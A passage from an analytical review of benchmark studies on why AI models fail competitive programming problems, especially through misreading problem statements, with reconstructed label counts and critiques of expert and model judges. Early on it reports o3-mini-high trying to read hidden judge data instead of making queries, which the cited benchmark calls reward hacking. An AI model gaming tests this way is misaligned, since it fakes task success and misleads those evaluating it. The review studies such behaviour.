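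An appendix gives two responses to one problem by o3-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer. In the problem, the judge hides an expression built from n copies of x and subtraction signs, and the program may make up to 500 queries to work out where the brackets go. In the first response, the program reads n and then tries to read the hidden expression from the input. According to the response, the expression is available there in "hack mode". On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" each other's programs by submitting tests that break them, and for an interactive problem such a test has to include the hidden data. According to MikeMirzayanov's guide, the problem statements describe the format of these tests.

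*LiveCodeBench Pro* calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model tries to pass the tests without solving the task. The model wrote in a code comment that a real solution would use queries, so it had not mistaken the problem for a non-interactive one. Yet in a live run, this program would read n and then hang, waiting for an expression that never comes, without making a query. GPT-OSS-120B's program for the graph problem would hang in the same way, so the logs of the two exchanges would not show which model had misread its problem.

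This also weakens the graph case a little. A model can assume an offline version because it misread the statement, or because it understood the statement but gave up on the queries. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation, which could be checked against the full text of the model's answer.

In the second response, o3-mini-high's program makes one query if n is 3. For any other n, it prints a fixed arrangement of brackets, which the model wrote is almost certainly wrong in many cases. The model produced this program after less than a minute of reasoning. Such a program does not hang, so it would normally get Wrong Answer, and this kind of giving up cannot explain the idleness verdicts. Trying to read the hidden data can explain them, because the program hangs waiting for input, but *LiveCodeBench Pro* does not report how many of o3-mini's idle programs did this.

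## Experts' labels on failed programs

An experienced contestant can often tell what is wrong with a rejected program by reading it. Two studies from June 2025 had strong contestants do this with programs written by models released that January. Only one of the studies has a label for misreading the problem.

### Labelling DeepSeek-R1's failures

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 80 problems from nine 2024 contests in the ICPC and its Chinese counterpart, the CCPC. In this study, mentioned earlier, annotators corrected programs by hand and then put the suspected errors back. The model wrote one C++ program per problem, and the online judges accepted five. Of the other 75 programs, 63 got Wrong Answer, seven Compile Error and five Time Limit Exceeded.

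Wei and colleagues used 80 of the 117 problems from the nine contests. They left out the 21 hardest, five that depended on images, two that did not accept online submissions, and nine whose statements were awkward to put in a prompt, for example because they had many tables or a very long background story. Long and cluttered statements are probably easier to misread, so leaving them out may have lowered the share of misreadings.

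DeepSeek-R1's pass rate is oddly low. It solved four of the 13 warm-up problems, none of the 36 at bronze level and one of the 31 at silver level. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, it solved 56.3% of the easy problems, which go up to a Codeforces difficulty of 2000. The two problem sets differ, but Wei and colleagues describe bronze-level problems as suitable for beginners. Something in their set-up may have held the model back, and if so, its errors there may not be typical.

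Two of the paper's authors, both top performers on a university algorithm team, labelled the failed programs. They began with 60 of the 75, described each error in a short phrase and grouped the phrases into categories. The team's leader settled disagreements. The finished scheme has 32 narrow labels and a category for everything else. One of the labels is "misunderstanding problem requirements", which means the model got the meaning of the description wrong and so designed its algorithm for the wrong task. This is very close to misreading as defined earlier.

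The annotators then labelled the remaining 15 programs separately, to see how well they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree by chance on 20% of cases, a kappa of 0.86 means that they agreed on about 89%.

That kappa is high but hard to interpret when a program can have several labels. Two annotators might agree on one error and disagree on another, and Wei and colleagues do not explain how they counted such cases. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), which used a similar procedure on older models, gives no kappa for this reason.

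### What the 10.6% is a share of

Of the errors that Wei and colleagues found, 10.6% were labeled as misunderstanding the problem requirements and 12.4% as "incorrect algorithm". These are shares of error labels, not of programs, because a program can have more than one label. For example, one program got the incorrect-algorithm label for a greedy choice and an edge-case label for failing to exploit special bounds on the input.

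Wei and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but the percentages fit a total of 161 labels. If the smallest share, 0.6%, represents a single label, the total must lie between 154 and 181. Within that range, only 161 gives the published shares for incorrect algorithms, misunderstandings and design errors as a whole (28.6%). The table shows the calculations for some of the shares.

| Label | Published share | Reconstructed count | Count as a share of 161 |
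|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 12.4% | 20 | 12.42% |
| Misunderstanding problem requirements | 10.6% | 17 | 10.56% |
| Edge cases or input boundaries | 8.7% | 14 | 8.70% |
| Off-by-one errors | 6.8% | 11 | 6.83% |
| Each of the rarest labels | 0.6% | 1 | 0.62% |

The same total exactly fits the percentages for 30 of the 32 narrow labels. The other two are off by a tenth of a percentage point, apparently because someone adjusted them to make the subtotals add up. "Others" is published as 7.0%, although 11 labels would be 6.8%. The published figure is what remains when the other rounded shares are subtracted from 100%. A total of 322 would also fit, but only if every count were even.

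In this reconstruction, each failed program has a little over two labels on average, and 17 labels are misunderstandings. If those 17 belong to different programs, DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the requirements in 17 of its 75 failures, or 23%. The true number could be lower, because a program with two misunderstandings might count twice. The calculation also assumes that the shares cover all 75 programs, including the 15 that the annotators labelled last.

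So the same labels give a figure of 10.6% if one counts errors and 23% if one counts failed programs. Some of the 17 programs probably had other errors that would have made them fail anyway, so neither figure means that misreading was the only problem.

The reconstruction also suggests that the kappa was based on too few misunderstandings to show whether the annotators could reliably distinguish them from incorrect algorithms. At the average rate, fifteen programs would have about 32 labels, and only three or four of those would be misunderstandings.

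### A permutation that repeats itself

Wei and colleagues give *Be Positive*, from the 2024 ICPC Kunming Invitational, as their example of a misunderstanding. The task is to arrange the numbers from 0 to n − 1 so that the XOR of the first k numbers is above zero for every k from 1 to n. XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ, so any number XORed with itself gives 0. If several arrangements work, the program must print the one that comes first when they are compared number by number from the left.

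For n = 5 the answer is 1, 0, 2, 4, 3. Zero can't come first, so the best start is 1, followed by 0 and 2. The XOR is then 3. Placing 3 next would make it zero, so 4 has to come before 3.

The printed code by DeepSeek-R1 fills a list with 1 in the odd places and 2 in the even ones. The annotators' note beside it explains that the model did not understand "permutation", in which no element repeats. The code certainly breaks that rule, but it breaks the XOR rule as well:

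| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| XOR so far | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| List from the printed code | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR so far | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the model had only missed the ban on repeats, it would have been looking for the earliest list of five numbers that keeps the XOR above zero, which is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The printed code does not produce that list either, so misunderstanding "permutation" cannot be the whole explanation.

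The code is also a fragment. It includes the loop that fills the list but does not read n or print a result, so the full program may do more. The model may have misunderstood the word, or it may have found no method and written a placeholder, as o3-mini did with its fixed arrangement of brackets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before each program, and that text might show which happened. Wei and colleagues say the annotators examined each program's structure, output and logic, but do not mention the reasoning.

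### A program that fits a misreading better

A more convincing candidate is another program, which Wei and colleagues print in full only to illustrate the model's output. The task is to find the maximum number of times the sequence CCPC can appear when the letters of a given string of capitals are rearranged. DeepSeek-R1's program sets aside three Cs and one P for every copy.

But two copies can share a C. The string CCPCCPC contains the sequence twice, once in letters 1 to 4 and again in letters 4 to 7. For this string, the program prints 1, but the answer is 2. The sample test does not expose the mistake because its string, ABCDCPCPC, has four Cs, enough for only one copy whether or not copies can share a C.

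This program would be correct on every input if the problem did not allow copies to overlap. It therefore solves a substituted problem with one added rule, the pattern that the comparison with two brute-force solvers is meant to detect. But the model may have understood the statement and not noticed that copies can overlap. As with the stick problem, a direct question could help distinguish these explanations. If asked how many times CCPC appears in CCPCCPC, a model that had added the rule should answer one.

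An annotator with only the code would have to choose between "misunderstanding problem requirements" and "incorrect algorithm". Wei and colleagues do not report which label they chose. With the reconstructed counts of 17 and 20, moving two labels from the algorithm category to the misunderstanding category would reverse their order. The difference between 10.6% and 12.4% is therefore too small to support much of a conclusion.

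### Misreadings under other labels

Some misreadings may not be among the 17 at all. *Rolling Stones*, from the CCPC contest in Zhengzhou, takes place on a triangular board divided into triangular cells. A four-sided stone rolls over its edges from cell to cell, and the number on its bottom face must match the number on each cell. The task is to find the fewest rolls that take it to a target. The annotators' notes on DeepSeek-R1's program say that it misinterpreted the board. Yet Wei and colleagues use the program to illustrate a search error, the failure to explore all reachable positions. (The caption gives the code for a different label, incorrect base cases in a recursion.)

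Row i of the board has 2i − 1 cells, and the printed code correctly stops the stone from rolling past the end of a row. But it wrongly lets the stone roll from cell j to cell j − 1 of the row below. On a triangular board, if cell j points upwards, it shares its lower edge with cell j + 1 of that row and meets cell j − 1 only at a corner.

This could be a misreading or a mistake in geometry, since a solver has to work out from the board's shape which cells are neighbours. The statement also illustrates a solution to the first sample, but a text-only model cannot see the picture. The paper shows only the label it is illustrating, so the program may have had the misunderstanding label too.

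Another example, from the Kunming contest, involves filling in missing scores. The problem statement requires every score to be between 0 and k. The printed part of the program distributes the remaining points without checking that each score is at most k, and the annotators mention that limit in their note. Wei and colleagues present this as an off-by-one error, but the model could instead have missed the limit in the statement.

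The scheme also has separate labels for wrong input and output formats. The reconstruction has only three of these, so the total would change little even if all three were misread formats. The edge-case label, used about 14 times, could include more misreadings, because many edge cases follow from a single clause in the statement. The count of 17 misunderstandings could therefore be too high or too low, since some may be algorithm errors or placeholders, and some misreadings may be under other labels.

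### Comparing o3-mini with human contestants

For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, experts including olympiad medalists compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. They chose o3-mini because its programs were the most readable. For each submission they recorded the verdict, the root cause and whether the program failed the sample tests.

Root causes are either errors in the idea or errors in the implementation. The published breakdown divides these into nine tags, none of which is for misreading. The last column below is an inference about how misreadings would be labelled.

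| Tag | o3-mini | Humans | Misreadings that could fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic logic error | 87 | 53 | A changed, missed or added rule |
| Inefficient algorithm | 14 | 11 | A misread limit on the input size |
| Corner case issue | 4 | 9 | A missed rule about a special case |
| Implementation logic error | 15 | 40 | One that looks like a slip, such as reversed signs |
| Input or output format error | 0 | 4 | A misread format |
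| Four other implementation tags | 9 | 20 | Few, such as an array too small because of a misread limit |

Each column adds up to slightly more than 125, so some submissions probably had more than one tag.

The biggest differences are that o3-mini made 34 more algorithmic logic errors and 25 fewer implementation logic errors. *LiveCodeBench Pro* concludes that models write reliable code but struggle with the reasoning needed to find a correct algorithm. The claim about reliable code is well supported, at least for o3-mini. The claim about reasoning depends on what the 87 algorithmic logic errors were. Some may be misreadings, because annotators had no tag for misreading and algorithmic logic is the obvious tag to use instead.

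The comparison also uses an equal number of failures from each side. Someone who makes few coding errors will have a larger share of idea errors among their failures, even if their ideas are no worse than anyone else's. So the extra 34 idea errors do not show that o3-mini gets the algorithm wrong more often per problem attempted.

The same effect matters for any measure of the share of failures caused by misreading. Suppose one model fails 100 problems, 10 of them through misreading, and its successor fails 20, 5 of them through misreading. The share rises from 10% to 25%, although the number of misreadings halves.

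o3-mini had 56 failures on the sample tests, while the human contestants had 11. *LiveCodeBench Pro* takes this as a sign that models do not make full use of the information they are given. It also notes that o3-mini could not run its code, and predicts that models with a terminal would make far fewer such mistakes.

Programs that failed the samples would be a good place to look for misreadings, because samples illustrate the rules. But the published figures do not include how many of these 56 programs are also tagged as having algorithmic logic errors. Some may be programs for interactive problems that hung on the first test.

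The annotation has other gaps. A second expert checked the topic assigned to each problem, but the appendix describes no such check for root causes. The experts analysed only o3-mini's failures in detail, because the work takes so long. *LiveCodeBench Pro* bases its claim that other models fail in the same way on what it calls preliminary manual checks.

### Is misreading a mistake or a cause?

Earlier studies of ordinary coding tasks disagreed about whether misreading is a type of bug or a cause of bugs. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* treats it as a type, "misinterpretation", which is its largest category at 20.77% of faulty samples from Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 types of mistake by GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, none of which is misreading. It classes misreading as a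 cause, mainly under "misleading coding question specification", which accounts for 56.19%.

That name implies that the wording of the task is at fault. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task was to check whether two words "have the same characters". The model's program also compared how often each character appeared, which is a reasonable reading of the phrase. When Chen and colleagues changed the phrase to "the same set of unique characters", the new program passed. An annotator using a scheme like that of Wei and colleagues might well have labelled the first program a misunderstanding, even though the statement was ambiguous and the model had contradicted nothing in it.

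## Labels on written plans and agent runs

Annotators who see only a failed program have to guess how the model interpreted the problem. Two studies from 2026 instead label plans that models wrote before coding and logs of agent runs. Misreadings look rare in both, but the labels are less reliable than the percentages suggest.

### Grading the plan before the code

Hadhoud and colleagues had each of 19 models write an editorial for a problem and then a program. They first prompted the model to restate the problem in its own words, explain the approach step by step and avoid actual code. They then gave it the statement again with its own editorial and instructed it to follow the editorial exactly. A misreading in the editorial was therefore likely to reach the program.

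Their grading scheme has four fields for understanding:

- **Wrong crucial detail** (yes or no): the plan asserts something that changes the meaning of the problem.
- **Missing crucial detail** (yes or no): the plan omits a constraint or subtlety that affects the meaning.
- **Misleading content** (none, minor or major): the plan contains extra statements that confuse the reader without affecting correctness. On their project page, Hadhoud and colleagues advise "major" for content that strongly steers the reader toward a wrong model.
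- **Difficulty of understanding** (0 to 5): how hard the original statement is to understand, whatever the plan says.

In the fields about the algorithm, the annotator judges whether the plan's method would solve the problem within its limits. If it would not, the annotator picks a cause, such as "wrong algorithm" or a correct algorithm that is too slow. A plan can be marked down for understanding, for the algorithm or for both. The scheme doesn't specify how to tell whether a wrong algorithm came from misunderstanding one of the problem's rules, so the annotator decides.

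### One expert and 22 plans

One expert used the scheme to label plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models, for the 11 problems of a 2025 midterm contest at the National University of Singapore. The expert, an IOI medallist who had also competed in the ICPC World Finals, did not know which model had written which plan.

DeepSeek-R1's plan for *Chained Maimai Slides* was the only one of the 22 plans to get a "yes" for a wrong crucial detail or for a missing one. It got a "yes" for both, along with the only "major" rating for misleading content. The expert judged seven plans algorithmically incorrect, five by DeepSeek-R1 and two by GPT-5. Of the seven, five had a wrong algorithm and two had a sound idea that was too slow. None of the seven led to an accepted program, while 12 of the 15 correct plans did.

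One of the 22 plans had a serious understanding error. It was among the seven incorrect plans and the ten whose programs failed. If the 22 plans were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the one-in-22 rate would run from about 0.1% to 23%. But they all come from one contest, and the expert found its statements easy, giving none a difficulty score above 2. Hadhoud and colleagues call severe understanding errors rare and describe the study as small but indicative.

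The expert's comments mention departures from the statement in four more plans. Both models' plans for *Easygoing Workplace* left out a guarantee, given in the input section, that a superior always has a smaller number than a subordinate. The expert did not mark this as a missing crucial detail, which seems right, because a method that gives correct answers without relying on the guarantee also gives them when it holds. The expert judged both plans correct.

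DeepSeek-R1's plan for a problem about overlapping shapes misdescribed the fraction to be maximised. The expert rated this as minor misleading content and thought the algorithm was correct but too slow. The error in the fourth plan, for *Arts and Computing Students*, is harder to dismiss as minor.

### Two plans by DeepSeek-R1

In *Chained Maimai Slides*, the supposedly invented rule was the one described earlier, that every button must have as many selected slides coming in as going out. Hadhoud and colleagues say this rule excludes valid solutions made of several separate cycles.

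That explanation doesn't fit the definition of a chain, which is the only sentence of the problem statement printed in the paper. In a chain, each slide starts where the previous one ended and the last returns to the first button, so the chain enters and leaves every button the same number of times. If each selected slide belongs to one chain and is used once, the model's condition follows from the statement.

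The condition also allows separate cycles. Suppose the selected slides go from button A to button B and back, and from C to D and back. Every button has one slide in and one out, but the slides form two separate cycles. Ruling this out would also require all the slides to be connected. The model called the selected slides "Eulerian", which sometimes implies that they are connected, but it defined the word only by the balance of slides in and out.

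The expert's tag for the gold editorial's algorithm is min-cost max-flow, a method for sending a quantity through a network at the lowest total cost. Whatever enters an intermediate point of such a network must also leave it, so the balance condition may be part of the correct solution. The condition would be wrong if a slide could be used more than once, or if some selected slides did not have to belong to a chain, and the printed sentence does not settle either question. The label may be right, since the expert read the whole plan and also found a crucial detail missing, but the excerpt does not show that the model added a rule.

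The other case is easier to test because the paper prints the whole statement. In *Arts and Computing Students*, students sit in a row of seats divided into adjacent pairs. A student may move into a neighbouring empty seat. The task is to rearrange the students so that every computing student (C) shares a pair with an arts student (A), or to report that this is impossible. Since students can't pass each other, their order never changes.

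DeepSeek-R1's plan seats as many arts–computing pairs as possible at the front, followed by the remaining arts students and the empty seats. That generally requires changing the order. The expert commented that the plan "assumes the student can be moved rather than shifted", but labelled it as having minor misleading content and a wrong algorithm, not a wrong crucial detail.

The problem would be far easier if students could move to any empty seat. With at least one seat free, they could sit in any order, and the answer would be yes whenever computing students did not outnumber arts students. The table compares the original problem with this substituted one on the three sample tests. Dots are empty seats.

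| Starting row | Posed problem | Free movement, with mixed pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| `C.AAAC` | Yes, for example `CAA.AC` | Yes, `ACACA.` |
| `AAA.CCAC` | No | Yes, `ACACACA.` |
| `CA.A.C.A` | Yes, for example `CA..ACA.` | Yes, `ACACA...` |

A program written for the free-movement problem would fail all three samples. It would give the wrong answer on the second, and on the other two it would put an arts student first when the row has to start with a computing student.

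Under the scheme's definition, a plan that lets students move freely contains a wrong crucial detail, because it changes what the Dean is allowed to do. The expert's label is still defensible. According to the comment, the understanding "becomes wrong" in the part of the plan headed "Key Insights", which suggests that the model's restatement of the problem was correct. The error may therefore be a false inference from the rule, that a series of single steps could produce any order, rather than a misreading of it. The plan also scans the row in both directions to check whether a solution exists, which would be unnecessary if order didn't matter.

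The model therefore did not cleanly solve the substituted problem, and the case is best left undecided, though it is better documented as a possible misreading than the slide problem is. Counting it as a misreading would raise the total from one plan in 22 to two, both among DeepSeek-R1's 11 plans.

GPT-5 also got "wrong algorithm" on *Arts and Computing Students*, for a different reason. It kept the students in order but paired unlike neighbours greedily from the left. The expert gave the counterexample `A.ACAACCAA`, which has five pairs of seats. GPT-5's method pairs the first computing student with the arts student on the left. This leaves an arts student alone on each side of that pair, and the row then needs six pairs of seats. Pairing the first two arts students with each other gives `AACAACCAA.`, which fits. GPT-5 understood the rules but chose a bad method, so this is an algorithm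 error. Both plans have the same recorded cause, and only the comments show that the failures differ.

### A model judge for all 19 models

Expert grading can take several hours, so Hadhoud and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to label the plans of all 19 models. They gave it each plan along with the problem statement and the gold editorial. Gemini labeled most plans as having no wrong or missing crucial details, though such errors were more common among open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Hadhoud and colleagues conclude that gross misinterpretation is relatively rare and algorithm errors are more frequent.

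They describe these results without percentages, but some can be recovered from their table of correlations. For each model, the table gives the share of programs accepted and the correlation (φ) between a "wrong crucial detail" label and acceptance. Suppose that a model wrote n plans, a of them led to accepted programs, and the judge flagged k plans, none of which was among the a. Then

φ = −√( k/(n − k) × a/(n − a) ).

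GPT-5's pass rate of 67.9% fits 55 accepted programs out of 81. If one plan was flagged and its program failed, the correlation is −√(1/80 × 55/26) = −0.163, which matches the published value. If some flagged plans had led to accepted programs, it would take more flagged plans to produce the same correlation, so the counts in the table below are minimums. DeepSeek-R1's correlation can't be produced if every flagged plan failed. The smallest count that fits is six flagged plans, one of which led to an accepted program.

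| Model | Plans | Accepted programs | Published φ | Plans flagged for a wrong detail, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 55 | −0.163 | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 16 | −0.054 | 1 (1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 38 | −0.176 | 6 (8%) |
| o3 | 83 | 38 | −0.279 | 7 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 8 | −0.140 | 12 (15%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 5 | −0.157 | 23 (28%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 2 | −0.114 | 28 (34%) |

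The same calculation across all 19 models gives at least 14%. "Relatively rare" fairly describes the judge's labels for GPT-5, but not for Gemma 3 27B, where the judge flagged at least a third of the plans. These figures count only wrong details, so including plans with missing details could raise them.

In this reconstruction, the judge flagged 212 plans, and only two led to accepted programs. If the labels were unrelated to success, about 28 would have, so the judge is clearly picking out bad plans. But a plan can also fail because its algorithm is wrong, so this does not show that the judge can recognise a misreading. Testing that requires comparing its labels with the expert's.

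### What the judge missed

Hadhoud and colleagues ran this comparison on the 22 plans that the expert had graded. The judge and the expert agreed on 90.9% of plans about whether a crucial detail was wrong (Cohen's kappa of −0.048), and on 95.5% about whether one was missing (kappa of 0.000). Despite the high percentages, these kappas mean the agreement was no better than chance.

Because the expert flagged only one plan for each type of error, these figures show what the judge did. An agreement of 90.9% on wrong details is 20 plans out of 22, so the judge and the expert disagreed on two plans. If the judge caught the plan the expert flagged, both disagreements are plans that only the judge flagged. If it missed that plan, the miss is one disagreement and the other is a plan that only the judge flagged.

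In the second possibility, the expert and the judge each flag a different plan and pass the other 21. Their observed agreement is 20/22, or 440/484. The agreement expected by chance is (21/22 × 21/22) + (1/22 × 1/22), or 442/484. Kappa is therefore (440 − 442)/(484 − 442) = −2/42, or −0.048. The table gives the results for both possibilities.

| Field | Plans on which they agreed | Kappa if the judge caught the expert's case | Kappa if it missed the case | Published kappa |
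|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong crucial detail | 20 of 22 | 0.463 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| Missing crucial detail | 21 of 22 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, missed both the wrong and the missing details that the expert found in the plan for *Chained Maimai Slides*. It flagged one different plan for wrong details and none for missing details. Because the expert found wrong details in only one of the 22 plans, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the expert on 95.5% of plans for that field, more than Gemini 3 Pro did.

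The figures for misleading content are just as poor. The expert gave three minor ratings and one major, all to DeepSeek-R1. Agreement of 81.8% with a kappa of 0.000 is possible only if the judge answered "none" for all 22 plans. The correlation table supports this, as it has no value for misleading content for either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, which means the judge's rating never varied across either model's plans for the full set of problems.

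The expert and the judge agreed on difficulty of understanding for seven of the 22 plans. This score rates the problem statement, so the expert gave each problem the same score for both models' plans. If the judge had done the same, the number of agreements would be even. Seven is odd, so the judge must have given at least one problem different scores for its two plans.

Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small sample and the rarity of positive labels, and they leave these fields out of their main analysis. Kappa is unstable under those conditions, and one missed case is too few to estimate how often the judge misses misreadings. But because the judge missed that case, there is no evidence that it ever identified a misreading that the expert also found. The judge did better on whether an algorithm was correct, with 81.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.611.

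The expert's label is also open to doubt, because the published case for *Chained Maimai Slides* is weak. The published figures don't identify the plan that only the judge flagged. It could be DeepSeek-R1's plan for *Arts and Computing Students*, in which case the judge's objection would be reasonable. No second expert graded the plans, so we also don't know how often two people would agree.

The claim that misunderstandings are rare therefore rests mainly on the expert's one case in 22. The judge misses some real misreadings and flags some wrong algorithms as wrong details, so its labels for the other models and contests could undercount or overcount misunderstandings and do not independently confirm the claim.

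### Labels on agent runs

An agent can run code and submit several times, so its log contains much more evidence than a single plan. Dong and Shigida tested agents on 216 Codeforces problems published after the models' release. The agents used SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model write, compile and run programs in a terminal, with an added tool for submitting them to Codeforces. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude, could spend up to $2 per problem and were told not to give up until Codeforces accepted a solution.

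OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then categorised the agents' behaviour in failed runs. Dong and Shigida report five categories, pooled across models. The last column is a reconstruction, explained below.

| Category | Published frequency | Count if the total is 430 |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient algorithm | 19.3% | 83 |
| Repeating similar failed approaches | 7.4% | 32 |
| Ineffective debugging or strategy | 7.0% | 30 |
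| Missing mathematical insight | 6.7% | 29 |
| Fundamental problem misunderstanding | 0.9% | 4 |

In the last category, which is close to misreading, the agent misinterprets core constraints or mechanics, and its solution does not address the actual task. This category accounts for 0.9%, but the total is unclear because Dong and Shigida refer to unsuccessful runs without saying how many there were. The percentages cannot be shares of the 216 problems, because the published 19.3% falls between 41 problems (19.0%) and 42 (19.4%). If all five percentages are shares of one total, rounded in the usual way, the smallest total that fits is 430. The misunderstanding category would then contain at least four runs.

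The five categories add up to 41.3%. Dong and Shigida call them the primary categories and do not explain the other 58.7%. The remainder may include unlisted categories of 0.9% or more, runs that fit no category, or runs that GPT-4.1 did not label. It can't consist only of rarer problems, since that would take more than 65 further categories of less than 0.9% each. Misunderstanding makes up 2.2% of the runs in the five listed categories, assuming each run has only one label.

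Some categories describe causes and others describe behaviour, so one run can fit two of them. An agent that misreads a rule and keeps submitting variations of the same wrong program fits both "fundamental problem misunderstanding" and "repeating similar failed approaches". For example, GPT-4.1 wrote that the agent working on problem 2104B "fundamentally misunderstood the nature of the required optimization" and that it kept returning to heuristics that did not match the requirements. Dong and Shigida give this as an example of repetition. The agent may have misread what it had to optimise, or it may have read the goal correctly but failed to find a way to reach it.

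Their two examples of misunderstanding are the stick problem (2096A), where the signs were misunderstood, and 2117E, where GPT-4.1 attributed repeated incorrect programs to a misunderstanding of the problem's "propagation mechanics". The first note identifies the misunderstood rule, but the second could mean either that the agent misread an operation or that it read the operation correctly and worked out its effects wrongly.

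Dong and Shigida do not publish the prompt they used with GPT-4.1, and they do not report that anyone checked its labels by hand or gave it editorials to compare with the logs. Even with a gold editorial for every problem, Gemini 3 Pro missed the expert's only case. GPT-4.1 is also fairly weak at solving contest problems. It solved 13.3% of those in Hadhoud and colleagues' set from the statement alone, so it may not always have identified the correct solution.

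Even if every label were correct, the 0.9% figure would not measure how often agents misread problems, because it covers only unsuccessful runs. It leaves out any run in which an agent misreads a rule, gets Wrong Answer, rereads the statement and then solves the problem.

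## Experiments that change the problem statement

An experimenter can give a model two versions of a problem statement and compare how often it solves each, whereas annotators who label failed programs have to work out afterwards why each program failed.

### Rewording a task and changing a rule

One kind of experiment rewords the problem without changing the task. For example, the tulip problem could become a story about a company that may open at most k shops along a street, never on neighbouring plots. The inputs and hidden tests would stay the same, so the same code would solve both versions. If a model solves the tulip version far more often than the shop version, the new wording has probably made the rules harder to read.

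A model may solve the original problem and fail the rewritten one for reasons other than misreading. The new text may be longer, or it may lack a word that hinted at the algorithm. The rewriter may have dropped a rule. The model may also have memorised a solution to the original, in which case its success there is weak evidence that it understood the statement.

The other design changes a rule of a well-known problem and keeps the rest close to the original. The tulip problem would work, since it is a textbook exercise with the limit k added. A lower solve rate alone wouldn't be enough to show that models missed the new rule, because the rule also makes the problem harder. The wrong programs would also have to match a solution to the old problem, and that solution would have to fail the new tests. *AlgoBench* (2026), which generates new problems from known ones, checks that the source solution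 no longer applies.

### AlphaCode in 2022

DeepMind tried both designs on AlphaCode, its 2022 system for contest problems, mostly using a small version with one billion parameters.

In one test, simpler statements raised the share of correct programs on all five problems tried. The share rose from 12% to 56% on *Mocha and Math* and from 1% to 85% on another problem. But the simpler statements also gave away the solution. In the original *Mocha and Math*, the solver has to make the largest number in a sequence as small as possible by repeatedly combining numbers with bitwise AND. The solver must work out that the answer is the AND of all the numbers. With the simplified statement, the solver only has to compute that AND, so the gain reflects both easier reading and easier problem solving.

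In a second, more informative test, DeepMind reworded a problem in five ways and sampled 50,000 programs for each version. The task was to find the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list.

| Task in the statement | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Largest product of two neighbours (original) | 17.1% |
| The same, with a long story | 19.4% |
| The same, with the calculation in words | 19.7% |
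| Smallest product of two neighbours | 0.1% |
| Largest product of any two numbers | 3.2% |
| Largest value of an undefined function of two numbers | 0.03% |

"Correct" apparently means correct for the original task, because the version with the undefined function has no right answer of its own. If the model had missed the change from largest to smallest, it would still have solved the original about 17% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero, so the model did respond to the change, though the sample outputs had also changed and may have helped. When the statement was changed to say "any two numbers", 3.2% of programs still solved the original version with neighbouring numbers, and the model may have missed the change in some of these.

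Swapping seven words for synonyms lowered the model's solve rate by only one percentage point on a larger set of problems. Removing the task description, leaving only the input and output sections and the examples, cut the rate from about 14% to 7%. Since the model could solve some problems without being told the task, presumably by guessing it from the formats and examples, a correct program does not prove that a model used the description.

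### Does a story help or hurt?

Later studies of retold problems give mixed results. *StoryCoder* (2026) had models turn contest problems into narratives and then solve them, with five attempts per problem. On Codeforces problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 52.2% to 58.9% and GPT-4.1 mini from 34.6% to 42.3%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 44.6% to 32.5%.

Haiku's result rose to 48.7% when it got the original statement along with the narrative. The fall may therefore have come from its narratives losing or distorting some rules, which the original statement would supply again. If so, Haiku might have misread the problems while retelling them, or left rules out.

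One way to limit such losses is to rewrite only the story. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) did this with 100 problems from the practice site LeetCode, telling the model that rewrote them to leave the input, output, examples and constraints unchanged.

Outside programming, *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) did the opposite, turning story-like brainteasers into formal mathematical problems. All three models tested then solved more of them. Of the 30 rewrites, 24 were equivalent to the originals and six had minor omissions, such as a missing constraint. Longer, more narrative text doesn't always hurt, and a rewrite may leave out a rule.

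### Rewriting textbook problems until models fail

Sayeedi and colleagues used the rewording design on a larger scale in October 2026. They started with 12 families of textbook problems, each in two versions. One version is in P, meaning an algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The other is NP-complete, and nobody has found such an algorithm for it.

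Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the statements, and four other models tried to solve the rewritten problems. If any succeeded, an analysis of the shortcut they had used guided the next rewrite. The process stopped when all four models failed or after ten rounds. Gemini could change the story and the order of the text, state limits indirectly and add true but irrelevant conditions. It had to keep the correct answer for every input, the input and output formats, the numerical limits and any rule for breaking ties. It also had to avoid words that name a structure or an algorithm, such as "tree" and "matching".

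Twelve models that had not taken part then attempted the problems, with one Python program per statement. Three were proprietary (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models), and nine were open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. Their average solve rates fell in both classes:

| Class | Original wording | Last rewrite | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
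| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

The NP-complete figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The same models average 35.4% across all the NP-complete statements, from lightly to heavily rewritten, but 41.9% on the last rewrites, even though accuracy reportedly fell almost steadily from round to round. The two averages may cover different mixes of statements.

### Were the rewrites equivalent?

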